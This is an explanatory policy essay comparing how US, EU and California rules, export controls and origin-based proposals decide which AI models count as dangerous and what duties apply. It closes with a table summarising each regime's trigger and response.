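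A model met this definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against the dangerous use. Models A and B would therefore both have met it if they were large enough. Whether Model C did would have depended on what "easily" meant. Courts face the same difficulty when they decide whether a weapon can be readily restored.

Developers only had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. While officials worked out a technical definition, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

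Ignoring safeguards makes sense for a reporting rule. A government may want to know what thieves would get if they stole Model A, and the model's filters don't affect the answer. But the filters matter a great deal when deciding whether the developer may sell access to the model. The order ignored safeguards when defining dangerous models but required only reporting from their developers, so it never had to treat a well-guarded model as if it were public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

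### The European Union and a protein model

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts detailed duties on others, such as hiring and credit decisions, regardless of which model a company uses. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and whether the strictest of them apply depends on the model's capability.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for AI models apply only to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Article 3 defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks well. Such a model usually poses systemic risk because it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have these capabilities, and the European Commission can designate other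 models as posing systemic risk. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. If Models A and B posed such a risk, both would face the strictest duties. This limit is sensible because openness makes an ordinary model easier for outsiders to inspect but also makes a dangerous capability harder to control.

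When a law judges models by comparison with the most advanced ones, a model can fall outside the law as the field progresses, even if it can do as much harm as before. Suppose Model B has just enough skill to help a trained group produce a pathogen. A year later, much stronger models exist and Model B no longer matches them, but it can still give the group the same help. The fixed computing threshold partly corrects for this, though it measures the resources that went into a model rather than what the model can do.

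Requiring a model to be general creates a different gap. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that designs proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence of building blocks, its shape or its function, and the model fills in what is missing. Researchers can use it to look for treatments and vaccines. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that other researchers doubt whether such tools add much real-world risk.

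Whether ESM3 is "general-purpose" depends on the definition. It can do many things with proteins, and its smallest version has 1.4 billion weights, above the one billion that the Act's introductory text mentions as a sign of generality. But in its guidelines, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines list models of weather and other physical systems as examples that don't qualify. ESM3 doesn't produce human language, so Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate it. However, another part of the Act lists biological sequences among the types of data that may matter to systemic risk.

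The downloadable version of ESM3, which is the smallest, may also fall below the guidelines' computing threshold. Qureshi and colleagues put its training at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, which seems too high. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so one pass of 771 billion tokens through a model with 1.4 billion weights would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, a fifteenth of the threshold. The larger figure fits the version with 98 billion weights, which is available only through an API with safety filters. If so, regulators using a rule based on computing would scrutinize the version with safety filters more closely than the one anyone can download.

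Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act.
- It could drop or loosen the language requirement in its guidelines, which aren't binding.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, for example by adding biological models to its list of dual-use exports.

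They consider designation the easiest option in the short term and would combine it with new guidelines. Amending the Act would take longer but fits the problem better. Designation would still mean comparing ESM3 with the most advanced general-purpose models, which is awkward because ESM3 is far better than most of them at protein design but can't write text. A model's inability to write text is no reason to exempt it if the concern is help with biological weapons.

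### California moves from models to developers

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have put much stronger duties on developers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, after an amendment, at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sought damages if they failed. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it included a simple version of marginal risk.

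Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so they would apply to a large model even when it did something trivial. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

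The objection about setting works better for Model A than for Model B. A regulator can ask where A's developer offers the model and to whom. Once Model B's weights are public, people can use it in any setting, so a regulator who waits to learn the setting has to wait until after release. Newsom's warning about small models is a different objection, that size is a poor measure of capability. ESM3 is a good example of this.

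A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies its main duties only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. All developers of models above the threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't let officials approve or block a release. California moved from a duty of care to a weaker duty of disclosure, and from a trigger based on the model alone to one that also depends on the company's revenue.

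Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued in July 2025 for going further in that direction, through what they call entity-based regulation of the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems. Their sample wording would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development for broadly capable AI.

They argue in part that training computation is becoming a worse measure of danger. Shortly after the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. A small version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. It is also unclear what counts towards the total when a developer has to restart a failed training run or uses one model to write training examples for another. Companies would have reason to choose the counting method that kept them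 just under the limit.

A trigger based directly on dangerous capability avoids this problem, but it gives companies a reason not to test their models, as liability for knowing releases does. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that researchers disagree about what the dangerous properties are and how to measure them, and that one purpose of regulation is to find out. A company's spending is much easier to establish in advance than these properties are.

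They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. Suppose a company has a very capable agent that lacks hazardous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Testing each model alone might miss what the two could do together. This also matters for Model C, since someone could pair it with another model that has the knowledge Model C's developer left out. Poor employee screening and careless protection of research secrets can also be dangerous, and a rule about models wouldn't address either.

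Under their approach, a company could report on new capabilities in any of its systems at regular intervals and before major decisions. Regulators wouldn't have to settle how much fine-tuning turns an old model into a new one. The approach could work with requirements ranging from disclosure to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

A company might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that very few companies could plausibly be at the frontier anyway. Their answer is weaker when it comes to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to small developers. They concede that their approach might then be inadequate, though they think it would still be necessary for risks at the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer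 for the models it wouldn't cover. Strict rules on who may use or possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

Open weights make this objection pressing. A small company that retrained a published model for biology and released the result would fall far below the $1 billion trigger, as would the attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. Company size is a good way to choose which frontier developers to inspect, but a law that relied on it alone would miss much of the danger that remains after a model's weights are published.

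### Voluntary testing in Washington

US federal policy in late 2026 is triggered by a model's capabilities but leaves testing voluntary. In April, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), this alarmed officials and helped push the White House towards some safety measures. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

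The order directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer can also choose partners for early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

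None of this is compulsory. The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or publishing a model. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved had pushed for mandatory testing, but Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks secured the voluntary version and the shorter 30-day window. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, before the order.

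The trigger covers only cyber capabilities. A model with Model B's pathogen skill but no hacking ability wouldn't qualify, however dangerous that skill was. The threshold is also secret, which may keep attackers from learning what the government can detect but prevents outsiders from judging whether it is set at the right level. Officials finalised the voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework also leaves out open models.

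The same order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. The government therefore invites developers for testing based on their models' capabilities, but prosecutes people based on how they use AI. Neither part of the order imposes a duty on developers before they publish a model's weights.

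Some companies want the government to go further. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework with independent audits, under which CAISI would test the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder. The administration still preferred agreements, and on September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These are the kind of company-wide measures Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, but no law enforces them. Under the terms, as Basu (2026) summed them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies are to press ahead and police themselves.

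Mandatory rules therefore come mainly from states such as California and New York, and they may not last. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft bill from June would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

### What export controls can reach

On June 12, ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing of new models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers everywhere. The government had no general power to approve releases, but its export controls were strict enough to take a product off the market.

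The directive worked only because Anthropic still held the weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration had announced a rule controlling exports of the weights of some advanced closed models, with a broad exclusion for models whose weights were public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

The exclusion follows from what export controls can do, even though it leaves the most accessible capabilities uncontrolled. A government can stop a company from exporting a secret file, but banning the export of a file that anyone can already download would accomplish little. Restricting future releases would be more effective, but it would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which Just Security argues would defeat the purpose of open access. Export controls also do little about domestic misuse, because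 an American attacker doesn't have to export anything.

Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. Computing power is one such point, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power abroad. Overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from which officials fear chips will be diverted.

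Controls like these may slow the training of future models and make the largest ones harder to run. They apply whether or not a model has a dangerous skill, and they can't remove such a skill from a model that is already public.

### Rules based on where a model comes from

Some members of Congress want restrictions to depend on a model's country of origin. On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They recommend barring such models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also call for an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product.

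The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models may be harder to replace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

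That complicates using a model's origin as a trigger. If an American company heavily fine-tunes a Chinese model, a regulator has to decide whether the result is still Chinese. Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid a similar question about when a modified model becomes a new one. A bill of materials would help with companies that keep honest records, but not with a supplier that hides its source.

A model's country of origin matters for some risks. The committees worry about dependence on suppliers that answer to Beijing and about behaviour that ordinary tests might miss, and both worries could apply to a Chinese model with no dangerous skills. For mass harm, origin is a poor substitute for capability, because an American open model with the same pathogen skills as a Chinese one would help an attacker just as much.

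Part of the committees' evidence is about capability. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. They add that someone could strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Those are good reasons to test open models before release and to improve defences, but weaker reasons for a federal procurement ban, which wouldn't stop criminals from downloading the model.

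A bill that advanced in Congress in September takes the mildest approach. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by October the executive branch had neither imposed a general ban nor put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, although Zhipu was already on the list.

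An article in Tech Policy Press proposed requiring developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, instead of banning foreign or domestic open models. The law would then apply to American and Chinese models under the same conditions. It would be hard to enforce against a developer with no business in the United States, but a government could still put duties on the American companies that host the model.

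| Regime | What triggers it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, general-purpose criterion | Holding a toxic chemical without a permitted purpose, or in a type or quantity that doesn't fit one | Prohibition |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | How dangerous a listed chemical is and how much peaceful use it has | Declarations, inspections and, for Schedule 1, strict limits |
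| *Sony v. Universal* (1984) | Selling a product capable of substantial lawful use | No liability merely for selling it |
| *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) | Distributing a product with the aim of promoting infringement | Liability for users' infringement |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025 | Making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child abuse images | Up to five years in prison |
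| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Dangerous capability, even behind safeguards; computing thresholds in the meantime | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for models | General-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Training computation and cost | Safety plans, a duty of care and possible damages |
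| California SB 53, in force since 2026 | Training computation and, for the main duties, company revenue | Published risk frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | A company's spending on AI research, for example $1 billion a year | Open, from disclosure to intensive inspection |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026), testing | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
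| US Executive Order 14409 (2026), enforcement | Using AI to break into computers | Priority for criminal prosecution |
| US export directive of June 2026 | Giving a foreign person access to either of two named models | Licence requirement |
| House committees' proposal of November 2026 | Chinese origin | Exclusion from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions |
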